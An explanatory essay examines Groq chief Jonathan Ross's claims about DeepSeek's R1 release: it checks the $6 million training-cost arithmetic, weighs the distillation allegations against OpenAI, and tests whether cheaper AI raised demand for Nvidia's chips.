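# Jonathan Ross's reaction to DeepSeek in early 2025

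## The DeepSeek release, the market fall and what Ross said

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that by its own account performed on par with one of OpenAI's best, and let anyone download it for free. A week later Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, lost close to $600 billion in market value in a day. Jonathan Ross, then chief executive of a much smaller chip company called Groq (unrelated to xAI's chatbot Grok), discussed the release for about an hour on 20VC, Harry Stebbings's venture capital podcast. Ross thought the achievement was real and important. He also thought investors had drawn the wrong lesson from it, because he expected cheaper AI to raise demand for chips.

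The disagreement is mostly about where the computing costs of AI fall. Training is the computation that produces a model, and inference is the computation that runs the finished model each time it answers a request. Both need compute, meaning chips and the work they do. A developer pays for a training run once, while the cost of inference grows with every answer. Companies usually charge for inference by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. From February 2025, DeepSeek charged $0.27 per million input tokens and $1.10 per million output tokens for V3, the model it released before R1.

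Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights (the numbers set during training) and run the model. Ross and many others call such models "open source". Anyone with suitable chips, in any country, can therefore sell inference on DeepSeek's models. Within days of R1's release, Groq was advertising itself as a place to run a model derived from R1.

### From V3 to the sell-off

DeepSeek, which belongs to the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, announced V3 on 26 December 2024. It advertised the model as three times faster than its predecessor and "the best value in the market" (DeepSeek, 2024). The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture of experts, a design that uses only a small part of the model for each token. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, which reduces the computation needed for both training and inference. Commentators soon cited V3's training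 cost, about $6 million, as R1's.

R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which means it writes out intermediate steps before answering. DeepSeek (2025) reported that it performed on par with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. The company released the code and weights under the MIT License, which allows commercial use. It also allowed distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, and published six smaller models it had distilled from R1.

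R1 is too large to run on a consumer laptop, and DeepSeek released small versions for that reason (Fortune, 2025). The small models caused some confusion, and Jeremy Kahn, *Fortune*'s AI editor, wrote incorrectly that R1 could run on a laptop, which would have alarmed sellers of data-centre chips if it were true. Fortune (2025) also reported on 27 January that DeepSeek's app had reached the top of the app store charts. The app would write paragraphs about human rights violations in Xinjiang and then replace them with a stock refusal. This censorship was much less consistent in the small models when people ran them on their own machines.

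That same Monday, Nvidia closed at about $118.50 a share, down from about $142. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* put the loss at slightly more than $589 billion. It was the largest one-day loss in value for any American company to that point, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. The Nasdaq index dropped 3.1% that day, and Arm, Broadcom and Oracle each lost more than 10%.

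V3 had been public for a month and R1 for a week, so investors learned little new about either model that Monday. This is only a guess, but the app's sudden popularity probably did more than any technical detail to bring the models to their attention.

### What people thought it meant

Three readings were in circulation within hours, and Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, covered all of them on the day.

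The investors who sold were betting that AI would need fewer chips. DeepSeek had reported training V3 on about 2,000 H800s, a weaker Nvidia chip designed to comply with US export controls, while xAI had built a cluster of 100,000 of the more advanced H100s.

Others thought that DeepSeek had overstated its efficiency and that the United States still led. Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said he had information that DeepSeek had secretly obtained 50,000 H100 chips. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, argued that whoever had more chips would still have the advantage, however efficient the models became.

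Others argued that cheaper AI would increase AI use, and so demand for chips. Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella invoked the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently raises total consumption of it, and Pat Gelsinger, the former head of Intel, wrote that "the markets are getting it wrong". By 4 February the argument had spread beyond the trade press, and Michigan Public (2025), a public radio station, was explaining William Stanley Jevons's work on Victorian coal use to its audience.

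These views are compatible, and Ross ended up holding roughly both. He doubted DeepSeek's account of its costs but still expected falling prices to increase demand.

### Ross and Groq

Ross's background is in chip design. He dropped out of high school, later took doctoral classes at New York University as an undergraduate, and left without a degree. He then joined Google and began the work that became the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's AI chip. The World Economic Forum's profile *Jonathan Ross* credits him with designing and implementing the core elements of the first version. Goldman (2024), in *Nvidia challenger Groq just raised $640 million for its AI chips*, says only that he "helped invent" the chip.

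In Julia Turc's interview *An endless demand for compute* (2026), Ross traced the TPU to a lunch with Google's speech recognition team in New York. The team had trained a model that transcribed speech better than people could, but Google had so little compute to run it on that only owners of its Nexus phones could use it. Ross started a "20% project", Google's term for work employees do alongside their main job, to move the model onto an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, then analysed how much Google would spend on capacity and concluded that it should build a dedicated chip instead.

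This experience could easily have shaped Ross's reaction to DeepSeek. The speech team's training run had succeeded, and the shortage of chips began afterwards, when people wanted to use the result. Ross's account may not be fully reliable, because he gave it about ten years after he left Google to start Groq, in an interview where he was still arguing that cheaper AI increases the demand for compute.

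Ross founded Groq in 2016 after a period at Google X, Google's laboratory for speculative projects. Groq's chips, which it calls Language Processing Units, do only inference, whereas Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) also handle training. The selling point of Groq's chips is speed. A GPU keeps a model's weights in external memory, and fetching them limits how fast it can produce tokens. Groq spreads the model across many chips and stores it in faster memory on the chips themselves. In 2024 Goldman described Groq's chips as both faster and far cheaper than Nvidia's GPUs. But Ross said in 2026 that a GPU serving a large batch of requests gives the lowest cost per token, and that Groq's chips have the economic advantage mainly where customers want answers quickly.

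Groq was growing fast but had not yet shown that it had a viable business. In August 2024 it raised $640 million at a valuation of $2.8 billion. Its cloud service had 300,000 developers, most of whom paid nothing, and just over 30 customers with paid access. Ross blamed limited capacity for the small number of paying customers and told Goldman that "we have more demand than we can possibly satisfy". That may well have been true, but demand for a free service is weak evidence that people will pay for it.

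Ross had a direct commercial interest in the argument he made about DeepSeek. Groq sold only inference, so he gained if customers and investors believed that demand for it would grow. If they decided that AI would need far fewer chips, Groq's case for raising and spending more money would weaken along with Nvidia's. Nadella, whose company rents out computing power, had a similar interest. Either man could still be right, but their confidence is weak evidence without the reasoning behind it.

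DeepSeek also gave Groq something to sell. According to the dates on its blog, Groq announced on 27 January, the day of the crash, that its cloud service was running DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. DeepSeek had made this model, one of its six smaller ones, by further training Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 on samples that R1 had generated. Groq offered it as a preview, for evaluation only, and cited a score of 94.5% on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Groq later added a second, smaller DeepSeek derivative, and by then it claimed to have almost a million developers.

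The announcement, Groq's *GroqCloud Makes DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B Available*, contains much of the case that Ross would make on the podcast. Ian Andrews, the company's chief revenue officer, called DeepSeek's decision to share its work "a game-changer" and predicted that "the demand for compute will be massive". The post also explains that reasoning models particularly suit a company like Groq because they produce many tokens before answering, so each question takes more inference and a slow chip leaves the user waiting. Groq told customers that it ran the model on its own infrastructure, that no data would reach DeepSeek's servers in China, and that it had no reason to keep their queries because "we don't do training – we do inference". Worries about China therefore also helped Groq, at least when they led users of DeepSeek's technology to choose an American host.

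### The two interviews

The first interview, 20VC's *Jonathan Ross: Deepseek Special* (2025), went up on 29 January, two days after the crash. Stebbings asked whether DeepSeek had really spent only $6 million, whether it had broken US export law to get its chips, and whether the Chinese Communist Party was using it to collect Americans' data. He also asked about Stargate, the $500 billion American data-centre project announced the week before. According to the timestamps in 20VC's YouTube edition, the conversation reached distillation, and DeepSeek's possible use of OpenAI's models, in under five minutes and stayed on the subject for about seven minutes. Nvidia's profit margins came up after forty minutes.

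Ross thought the release deserved the attention it was getting, but he did not accept that the advertised training cost reflected everything it took to build the model. He thought the market was wrong to expect demand for chips to fall, because lower prices would increase use of AI and so require more inference. He called the release "Sputnik 2.0", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957, meaning that America was now in a contest with China that it could no longer avoid.

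Ross agreed with Nadella and Gelsinger about the demand for chips and disagreed with the investors who sold. He only partly agreed with the people who doubted DeepSeek's efficiency. He shared their suspicion of the cost figure, but it didn't reassure him, and his comparison to Sputnik suggests he didn't think the American lead was secure.

Ross returned to the programme on 17 February for 20VC's *Jonathan Ross, Founder & CEO @ Groq* (2025), subtitled "NVIDIA vs Groq". DeepSeek was no longer the main subject, but the topics still included China's AI strategy, along with "Why NVIDIA Loses Inference" and "Why Most Dollars Into Datacenters Will Be Lost". The last two make it too simple to describe Ross as an optimist about chip stocks. He expected the world to need more chips, but that left open who would sell them and whether the people paying for data centres would get their money back. In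 December 2025, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired Ross along with most of his team, as Fortune (2025) reported.

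## What the $6 million training figure showed

Ross told 20VC that DeepSeek had spent about $6 million on GPU time. But he called the presentation of that figure partly marketing because, he said, the company had also spent "a lot more" getting training data from OpenAI's models. He was right about the GPU time. The evidence that DeepSeek got training data from OpenAI's models is weaker, and nothing public suggests that the data cost more than the training.

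### Checking the arithmetic

Ross worked from 2,000 GPUs (graphics processors) running for 60 days, which is 2,000 × 60 × 24 = 2.88 million GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that costs about $5.8 million.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives figures within a few per cent of this. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for 2.788 million GPU-hours (about 57 days) and calculated a total of $5.576 million by assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The dollar total is notional, because DeepSeek probably wasn't paying that rent. It mostly runs its own data centres, according to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

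The GPU-hours matter more, and there is a rough way to check them. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, took 2.664 million of the GPU-hours. Based on the model's parameter count and the number of training tokens, each chip averaged about 340 trillion operations per second. An H800 can do almost 1,000 trillion at 16-bit precision, and more at the 8-bit precision that DeepSeek used for part of the work. DeepSeek therefore needed about a third of the chip's 16-bit peak, which is ordinary for a large training run. Anyone can check the parameter count by downloading the model. The token count was reported by DeepSeek and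 can't be checked the same way, but it would have to be badly wrong to change this conclusion.

Directly below the total, DeepSeek wrote that it excluded earlier research and "ablation experiments", trial runs that change or remove one component to see what it contributes. The total also excludes salaries and data, since it is just hours multiplied by an hourly price. Ross's complaint about marketing is fair in that DeepSeek stressed its "economical training costs" more than once. But DeepSeek also stated the figure's main limits, which many commentators omitted.

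20VC's list of questions for the episode treated the figure as R1's, a common mistake, and named the chips as H100s. The figure is for V3, which was trained on H800s. The error about the chips makes little difference to the cost because, as Patel and colleagues explain, an H800 computes as fast as an H100 and only has slower network links. The error about the model matters more, because nobody outside DeepSeek knew in January 2025 what R1 had cost. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek had deliberately left R1's cost out of its R1 paper to avoid revealing how many GPUs it had.

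DeepSeek published the figure for R1 in September 2025, when the journal *Nature* printed a peer-reviewed version of the paper. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives 147,000 H800 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 an hour. That total covers both R1 and R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained while developing R1.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
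| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The new figure also caused confusion. Reuters' *DeepSeek's Hit AI Model Cost Much Less to Train than Reported* (2025) compared the $294,000 with much larger figures for American models. But R1 starts from V3's base model, so the $294,000 is in addition to V3's cost. The total is about $5.9 million, so "$6 million for R1" is roughly right by accident. DeepSeek also mentions preparatory experiments on a smaller model with A100 chips, but doesn't give their cost. If the figures are accurate, the suspicion about R1's hidden compute was mistaken, at least for the final runs, which took about 5% as many GPU-hours as V3.

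Ross also said that an early version of Meta's Llama had taken a similar amount of GPU time. This is loosely true. In 2023 Meta reported about 1.0 million GPU-hours for the largest of its first Llama models and 1.7 million for the largest Llama 2, both on older A100 chips. V3 took more hours than either, on faster chips. So the run wasn't unusually small for an open-weight model, and the surprise was the model's quality. Patel and colleagues put the training cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was closer to V3 in quality, in the tens of millions of dollars. They also cite estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about fourfold each year, so V3 was ahead of the trend, but not drastically.

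### Why the run was cheap

Part of the answer is the mixture-of-experts design, which Ross described on the podcast. Most layers of V3 contain many small networks called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts, runs only the few with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. One additional expert runs for every token. V3 therefore uses only 5.5% of its parameters for each token, and a conventional model of the same total size would need about 18 times as much computation. That overstates the saving, since such a model would probably be better than V3, but the saving is still large.

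With this design, the router can end up sending most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the others untrained and their chips idle. The usual remedy is to penalise imbalance during training, but this also makes the model somewhat worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a small adjustable bonus that affected only the routing. After each training step, it lowered the bonus for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones.

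DeepSeek saved more by using 8-bit arithmetic and overlapping computation with communication between chips. It described its 8-bit training as the first validation of the method on a model this large. Patel and colleagues say the leading American labs had been using 8-bit training for some time. Both could be true, since those labs rarely publish their methods.

Ross put more weight on data. Scaling laws are formulas that researchers fit to many training runs, to predict how a model's errors fall as it grows and trains on more text. A well-known one, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, is:

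L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from the runs. D counts tokens regardless of quality, so the curve holds only for text like that used in the runs. Ross argued that scaling laws assume uniform quality, and that a developer with better data can get the same result from fewer tokens.

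Ross was right about scaling laws, but training on OpenAI's outputs is a poor explanation of V3's low price. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3, and pre-training on them took 96% of the GPU-hours. Model-written answers of the kind Ross had in mind would mostly enter in post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason. V3's post-training cost about $10,000. If DeepSeek used OpenAI's outputs in that stage, they could have made V3 better for the money, but they wouldn't have made the run much cheaper.

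### Learning from an "answer in a box"

Data quality matters more for R1. Ross compared DeepSeek's approach to AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go in 2017 by playing against itself, without any human games. As it got stronger, its games became better training data, which made it stronger again. This requires an automatic way to tell good play from bad, which Go provides because its rules determine who won.

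Ross called the equivalent in R1 an "answer in a box", and he described the method accurately. *DeepSeek-R1* explains how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The model gets a maths problem, writes out its reasoning, and puts the final answer in a set format, such as inside a box. A simple program compares the answer with the known one and gives 1 point if they match and 0 if they don't, so nobody has to write or grade the reasoning. For programming problems, a compiler instead runs the code against test cases.

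For each question, R1-Zero produced 16 attempts, and DeepSeek scored each one relative to the others:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and we ignore a separate reward for correct formatting, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and the tokens in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. The model therefore needs problems that it solves only some of the time, which is one reason the method needs a strong base model like V3.

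During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also got much longer, and it began to stop and recheck its work, although DeepSeek had rewarded only correct answers and formatting.

The method works only where a program can check the answer, so DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs. It used a second model to score helpfulness, and found that R1's scores rose while its programming got worse.

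The AlphaGo Zero comparison fits R1-Zero well but is a poor fit for distillation. AlphaGo Zero had no stronger player to copy, while Ross was arguing that DeepSeek had a stronger model to copy.

### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI?

Ross stated as fact that DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's outputs. OpenAI was saying much the same. Shortly after R1's release, both OpenAI and Microsoft claimed that DeepSeek had partly trained it on ChatGPT, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank. OpenAI's more specific accusation was that DeepSeek had tricked its models into revealing their reasoning, which OpenAI normally hides, as Nathan Lambert, who helps build the open Olmo models, recalls in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

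DeepSeek, by contrast, says in the revised *DeepSeek-R1* that V3's base model was trained on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not "intentionally" add OpenAI's outputs in the final phase of pre-training, and it told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

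R1 learned from about 800,000 worked examples. DeepSeek says that about 600,000 of them were reasoning examples written by an earlier version of R1 and filtered for correct answers. Before that, DeepSeek had fine-tuned the model on a few thousand of R1-Zero's solutions, which people and V3 had rewritten to be easier to read.

The strongest evidence on DeepSeek's side is R1-Zero, which had no worked examples to copy in this stage. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, only about two points higher than R1-Zero. The later stages helped much more with programming, following instructions and writing. So if OpenAI's outputs did get into the fine-tuning data, they probably did more to make R1 pleasant to use than to improve its mathematics. This conclusion relies on DeepSeek's description of its own training. Subbarao Kambhampati, who refereed the *Nature* paper, said in Science News' *A look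 under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", which lets others test the method. But outsiders who reproduce the method can show only that it works without OpenAI's data, not that DeepSeek trained R1 without it.

The accusations grew in 2026. In February, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and using new methods to avoid detection (Taipei Times, 2026). Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic said it had traced some of the accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers, whose prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which a developer would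 want for training a reasoning model. But DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of the exchanges, under 1%, and Anthropic did not connect them to R1.

Lambert thought 150,000 samples was "only scratching the surface" and would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he argued that distillation had mattered more before labs scaled up reinforcement learning. This supports Ross a little, since he was talking about early 2025. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) also grants that outputs from frontier models are very useful for starting a model on reasoning, but denies that they are the main source of Chinese progress.

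Helen Toner, who runs a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, found strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but thought this was unlikely to be the main reason they keep up (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026). Her colleague Lohn wrote in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026) that it is unclear whether American law prohibits the practice, though it does break the American companies' terms of service.

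Yusuf Mahmood went further in written testimony for a House committee, saying that DeepSeek carried out a distillation attack to create R1. He noted that DeepSeek's own paper describes using external data. That is weak support for his claim, because the paper describes OpenAI's answers turning up in web pages and traces the reasoning examples to DeepSeek's own models.

DeepSeek probably distilled American models at some point, and quite possibly did so for R1. It is much less likely that R1's reasoning came mainly from OpenAI.

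### Where the rest of the money went

Ross's claim that DeepSeek spent "a lot more" than $6 million on distillation is the weakest part of his account. Neither Anthropic's post nor the published reports of OpenAI's memo give a cost for the distillation, and OpenAI's prices make his claim hard to believe. In January 2025, OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, its best reasoning model on general sale. At that price, $6 million would buy 100 billion tokens. R1's 800,000 examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, so DeepSeek would have had to buy more than twenty times as much text as it used in that stage, even if every example had come from OpenAI. With cheaper models, $6 million would have bought even more text. DeepSeek could have thrown most of it away, or used it in ways it hasn't disclosed, but this would be a strange way for a company with plenty of its own GPUs to spend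 its money.

The exchanges that Anthropic counted would have cost far less. Lambert guessed that the other two Chinese companies used 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were similar, they would total 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens and cost $90,000 to $225,000 even at o1's price.

Ross was still right that DeepSeek had spent far more than $6 million. Patel and colleagues estimated that its servers had cost about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million to operate them. They believed it had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. These are outside estimates. They cover machines that DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer and used for trading and serving customers as well as research, so most of that money isn't a hidden cost of V3.

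According to Patel and colleagues, a team spent several months and many GPU-hours developing one of DeepSeek's main inventions, a way of compressing the memory a model keeps of the conversation so far. A rival who copied the published recipe could skip that work and might train a similar model for about $6 million, but DeepSeek had to pay for the experiments first.

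## Whether cheaper AI meant more demand for chips, and for Nvidia

DeepSeek published its methods, so other developers could use them to do the same work with fewer chips. Total demand for chips would then depend on how much more AI people used at lower prices. Nvidia's prospects also depended on whether buyers chose its chips or a competitor's.

### The case for selling Nvidia

On 24 January 2025, the Friday before the crash, Jeffrey Emanuel, a software developer and former hedge fund analyst, published a 12,000-word case for betting against Nvidia. According to Slashdot's *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse*, which draws on a MarketWatch article, Emanuel counted only 35 readers the next day. Then two well-known investors shared the essay with their millions of followers. The timing fits the headline's claim that he helped spark the collapse, but it's hard to know how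 many people sold because of the essay.

Emanuel expected AI to transform the economy, but he objected to Nvidia's share price, which was about 20 times its expected sales for 2025. He thought even a modest disappointment would hurt at that price. He asked what would happen if sales grew by 85% instead of more than 100%, or if the gross margin (the share of revenue left after product costs) slipped from 75% to 70%.

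Willison (2025), in *The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia*, lists four advantages that Emanuel thought protected Nvidia's margins: reliable Linux drivers, the CUDA programming platform that most AI engineers know, fast links between chips, and profits large enough to pay for more research. Emanuel saw threats to all four. New programming tools let developers write code that runs on several makers' chips. Cerebras, which makes a single chip from a whole silicon wafer, and Groq had designed systems that didn't need Nvidia's links. Nvidia's largest customers, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, were designing their own chips. Those chips didn't have to match Nvidia's to be worth building, because the customers would avoid paying Nvidia's margin.

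DeepSeek made all this worse. Emanuel accepted a claim then circulating online that DeepSeek had trained V3 about 45 times as efficiently as its competitors trained their models. He suggested that, on a naive reading, total demand for compute would fall by a factor of 25 or 30. The figure of 45 was probably too high. A few weeks later, the research group Epoch AI estimated that V3 had needed about a tenth of the training compute of comparable models.

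But much of Emanuel's case did not depend on DeepSeek. Training connects thousands of chips, so fast links between them matter a great deal, while inference can run on a handful. Reasoning models were moving work towards inference, where Nvidia's advantage was smaller. The boom in inference that Ross predicted could therefore raise demand for chips and still hurt Nvidia.

### Ross's reply

Ross told 20VC in January that the market had confused training with inference. He said that training compute grows with the number of researchers, who start the training runs, while inference compute grows with the number of users, who are far more numerous. He argued that a cheap, good model attracts users and that every query they make uses chips. He concluded that Nvidia was "more valuable thanks to DeepSeek, not less valuable".

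Ross's evidence came from Groq, where he said each price cut had brought in more developers. This shows that people respond to price, but one seller's experience is a poor guide to the whole market. Some of those developers presumably switched from other providers, which adds nothing to total demand, and most of Groq's developers weren't paying.

Ross also responded to the worry about rival chips, arguing that inference start-ups like Groq help Nvidia by taking the low-margin work. This makes sense if Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, because a GPU sold for cheap inference can't go to a customer who would pay more, for instance to train a model. If start-ups serve the customers who care most about price, Nvidia can keep its margins high. Once Nvidia has chips to spare, though, Groq could be taking sales from it.

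The view that DeepSeek made Nvidia more valuable is hard to reconcile fully with Ross's February interview, for which 20VC listed "Why NVIDIA Loses Inference" as a topic. Nvidia could lose share in inference and still grow if training or the whole market grew fast enough. But the extra demand Ross expected from DeepSeek was mostly for inference, so if Nvidia was going to lose that business, it's less clear why DeepSeek would make the company more valuable.

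### When efficiency raises demand

Jevons observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal after James Watt's steam engine reduced the amount needed for each task. On 27 January 2025, Nadella applied the idea to AI, writing in a post that as it became more efficient, "we will see its use skyrocket" (quoted in Digitopoly's *Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox*, 2025).

Whether this happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity ε stays constant, the quantity people buy at price P is:

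Q = A / P^ε

Here A is a constant that sets the size of the market. Suppose a new method cuts the chips needed per token by a factor g, and sellers pass on the whole saving. The price per token falls by a factor g, so people buy g^ε times as many tokens. Each token needs 1/g as much chip time, so total chip use changes by a factor of g^(ε−1). It rises only if ε is above 1. For a tenfold gain in efficiency:

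| Elasticity | Tokens used | Chips needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | unchanged | one tenth |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | about a third |
| 1 | 10 times | unchanged |
| 1.67 | 46 times | 4.6 times |

In his rough calculation, Emanuel divided demand by 25 or 30 after a 45-fold gain, which implies an elasticity between 0.11 and 0.15. People would barely use more AI even though it had become 45 times cheaper. That seems very unlikely for such a new technology. Emanuel acknowledged that fast growth might outweigh the effect, but he didn't treat lower prices as a cause of the growth.

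The last row of the table uses Ross's elasticity. He said that in each decade the cost of computing falls 1,000-fold, people buy 100,000 times as much, and they end up spending 100 times as much. The implied elasticity is:

ε = log(100,000) / log(1,000) = 5/3 ≈ 1.67

These numbers are consistent with each other, but they can't have held for long. Over five decades, 100-fold growth per decade multiplies spending by 10 billion. Epoch AI puts American spending on computing hardware at about 0.6% of GDP, or roughly $170 billion. Dividing that by 10 billion implies that the entire United States spent $17 on computing hardware in the mid-1970s. The fall in cost looks too steep as well. Epoch AI cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that computing became more than a trillion times cheaper between 1945 and 2006, or around 100-fold per decade.

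The elasticity has also changed over time. American spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, which fits Ross's argument. After the dot-com crash that share fell, even though computing kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI attributes the fall to market saturation, since someone who already has a smartphone has little use for a second.

The example of coal is also a weak guide. Epoch AI notes that most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces total consumption, because people's extra use cancels only part of the saving. More efficient cars tend to save fuel overall, but more efficient use of water has often led people to use more of it. Efficiency has no consistent effect on total use, so Nadella's and Ross's conclusion needs evidence specific to AI.

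Epoch AI nevertheless agreed with them that spending would rise, for two reasons. One is that AI can replace other things people pay for, especially labour. Wages and other pay make up about 60% of American GDP, 100 times the share that goes to computing hardware, so the market could grow a long way before it saturates if AI can do most jobs. Growth at Ross's rate would close that gap in a decade, unless GDP grew too. If AI got no better than a good chatbot, Epoch AI expected the market to saturate and spending to fall.

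The other reason is that better methods make large training runs more worthwhile. Several of V3's innovations, including how it balances the load between experts, should still help in much larger models. A lab that can get more from each chip has a reason to use more chips. Ross had less reason to expect training demand to grow, because he tied it to the number of researchers.

### How much compute was inference?

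Ross said that most compute goes to inference, but this was wrong for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion that year on compute for research and training, and about $1.8 billion on inference. The numbers come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last months of the year. They also probably exclude what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI thinks that was less than OpenAI's own inference bill, in which case including it would bring inference spending to less than $3.6 billion, still well below the amount for research and training.

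Investors had some reason to care about training costs, because OpenAI was then one of the world's largest buyers of AI compute and about three-quarters of its compute spending went to developing models.

But Ross was right about the direction. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development. Press reports put its total cloud bill that year at $16 billion, which would mean roughly $8 billion for each. On those figures, inference spending more than quadrupled in a year, while spending on research and training rose by around 60%.

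He may also have been right about the industry as a whole. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute had less than half of the world total at the end of 2025. The rest probably includes a lot of inference for open-weight models and social media recommendation systems, though Epoch AI doesn't attempt a full breakdown.

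The distinction between training and inference is also less clean than Ross made it sound. Training a model the way DeepSeek trained R1-Zero requires the model to generate many attempts at each problem, which is the same kind of work as answering a user.

### What happened to spending

The collapse in demand that investors feared in January 2025 didn't happen. Nvidia's revenue more than tripled between the quarter ending in October 2024, before R1's release, and the same quarter of 2026. The table's figures come from AlphaStreet's *NVDA Earnings*, Nvidia's results for 2025 and its announcement of 17 November 2026. The data-centre figure for 2024 is calculated from the growth rate Nvidia gave a year later.

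| Quarter ending in October | Revenue | Data-centre revenue | Net income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | $35.1 billion | $30.8 billion | $19.3 billion |
| 2025 | $57.0 billion | $51.2 billion | $31.9 billion |
| 2026 | $115.8 billion | $107.6 billion | $65.3 billion |

Nvidia's revenue growth did slow at first, to 62% in the year to October 2025, well below the 85% that Emanuel had raised as a worrying possibility. It then rose to 103% the next year. The gross margin in the latest quarter was 74.8%, almost the same as when he wrote. Nvidia expects it to fall to 71–72% in the following quarter, on revenue of about $130 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That forecast assumes no sales of data-centre computing chips to China.

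By early October 2026 Nvidia's shares were at a record high and its market value was close to $6 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026). That is about twice its value after the DeepSeek crash, so anyone who had shorted the stock on Emanuel's advice and held the position would have lost a lot of money. Profits rose even faster than the share price, so investors were paying less for each dollar of profit, and Bloomberg described the valuation as near multi-year lows. This fits Emanuel's view that the shares had been expensive, but he underestimated the profits.

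Nvidia's share price is a noisy measure of demand for its chips. On 23 November 2026, the day Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, the company gained more than $1.1 trillion in value during the session, according to a social media post relayed by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia adds $1.1 trillion in a single session, a stock market first* (2026). The gain was nearly twice what Nvidia lost over DeepSeek, though demand for chips had presumably changed very little that morning.

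Spending by Nvidia's customers is more direct evidence of demand. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that capital spending by the largest cloud companies was growing by about 70% a year, and that global spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to a November summary in Epoch AI's *Publications*.

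### Was efficiency the cause?

Ross predicted that demand for chips would rise because AI would get cheaper. Demand did rise, but the evidence that cheaper AI caused the increase is much weaker.

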